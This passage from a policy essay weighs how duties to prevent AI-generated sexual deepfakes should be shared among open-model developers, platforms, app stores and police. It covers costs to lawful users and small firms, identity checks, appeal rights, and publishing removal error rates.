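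That calculation favours a duty to take reasonable precautions over unlimited liability. However, it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The women in the fakes don't get the $10 million, and they never agreed to be harmed for the sake of those who do. A government could reduce this unfairness with a modest levy to fund support for victims, much as Roman and Farrell suggest that a pollution tax can reimburse people harmed by pollution.

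The fairest division gives the developer of an open model demanding duties before release and light ones afterwards. The developer should filter the training data, test the model, and publish what it did in enough detail for outsiders to check. It should not have to monitor what people do with the model on their own computers, because it could do so only by building surveillance into the software. The duties before release will probably deter some useful work, as defenders of open models may object, but so do safety rules for most products.

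### Costs to people outside the dispute

Any of these duties can also harm people who have no part in the abuse. Filters can refuse innocent requests from lawful users, who rarely appear in the statistics because most of them give up. A narrow rule, such as a ban on digitally undressing real people, keeps these mistakes rare.

Compliance is a heavier burden for small developers because much of its cost is fixed. A $100,000 safety test would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, though, since many nudify operators are small. It makes more sense to base the duty on what a product can do and how many people use it. Governments and large companies could also supply tested filters and hash lists for free, so that a two-person company doesn't have to build its own.

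Identity checks burden every user. If one user in 1,000 would make a sexual fake, a service that demands a passport collects documents from 999 innocent people for each abuser it identifies. Criminals could steal those documents, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. A service that refuses to make sexual fakes avoids these burdens. Checks are easier to justify where lawful and criminal requests look identical, as with voice cloning. Even there, a service could ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, which is more relevant than the customer's passport.

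### Holding private enforcers to account

Giving companies these duties is responsibilization, in Garland's sense. That isn't a decisive objection, since the product that needs changing is often their own. But the criticism applies if a government tells platforms to remove fakes and then stops investigating the men who make them. Scott and Goldstein say police should not aim merely to rid themselves of work, and that criminal investigation and arrest usually remain their job because others lack the authority.

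Companies also differ from individuals because their precautions give them power over other people. A woman who hides her photographs restricts only herself, whereas an app store that closes an account can end someone's business. Payment companies have similar power over lawful artists. A company that polices others for the public should therefore be accountable to the people it polices as well as to the regulator.

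App stores and platforms should offer the same notice and right of appeal that would make payment controls fairer. The notice should include the company's evidence so that an honest developer can respond to it. Appeals against serious penalties should go to someone outside the company.

Published figures can show whether the system works, but only if they include mistakes. Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 images in a year. One wrongly removes 100 lawful images and leaves up 5,000 abusive ones that people reported. The other wrongly removes 2,000 and leaves up 200. If they published only the number of removals, they would look identical, and a regulator that rewarded high numbers would encourage both to remove more. Independent reviewers could estimate both kinds of error by checking a random sample of removals and of rejected reports.

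Those samples would have to be private because they contain images that victims want nobody to see. Reviewers would need the victims' consent or strict limits on access, which makes the figures slower and more expensive to produce. Victims also need the right to appeal. If a platform wrongly rejects a woman's report, she is at least as badly off as someone whose lawful picture it removes. An appeals procedure open only to the person who posted the image would repeat the unfairness it was meant to correct.
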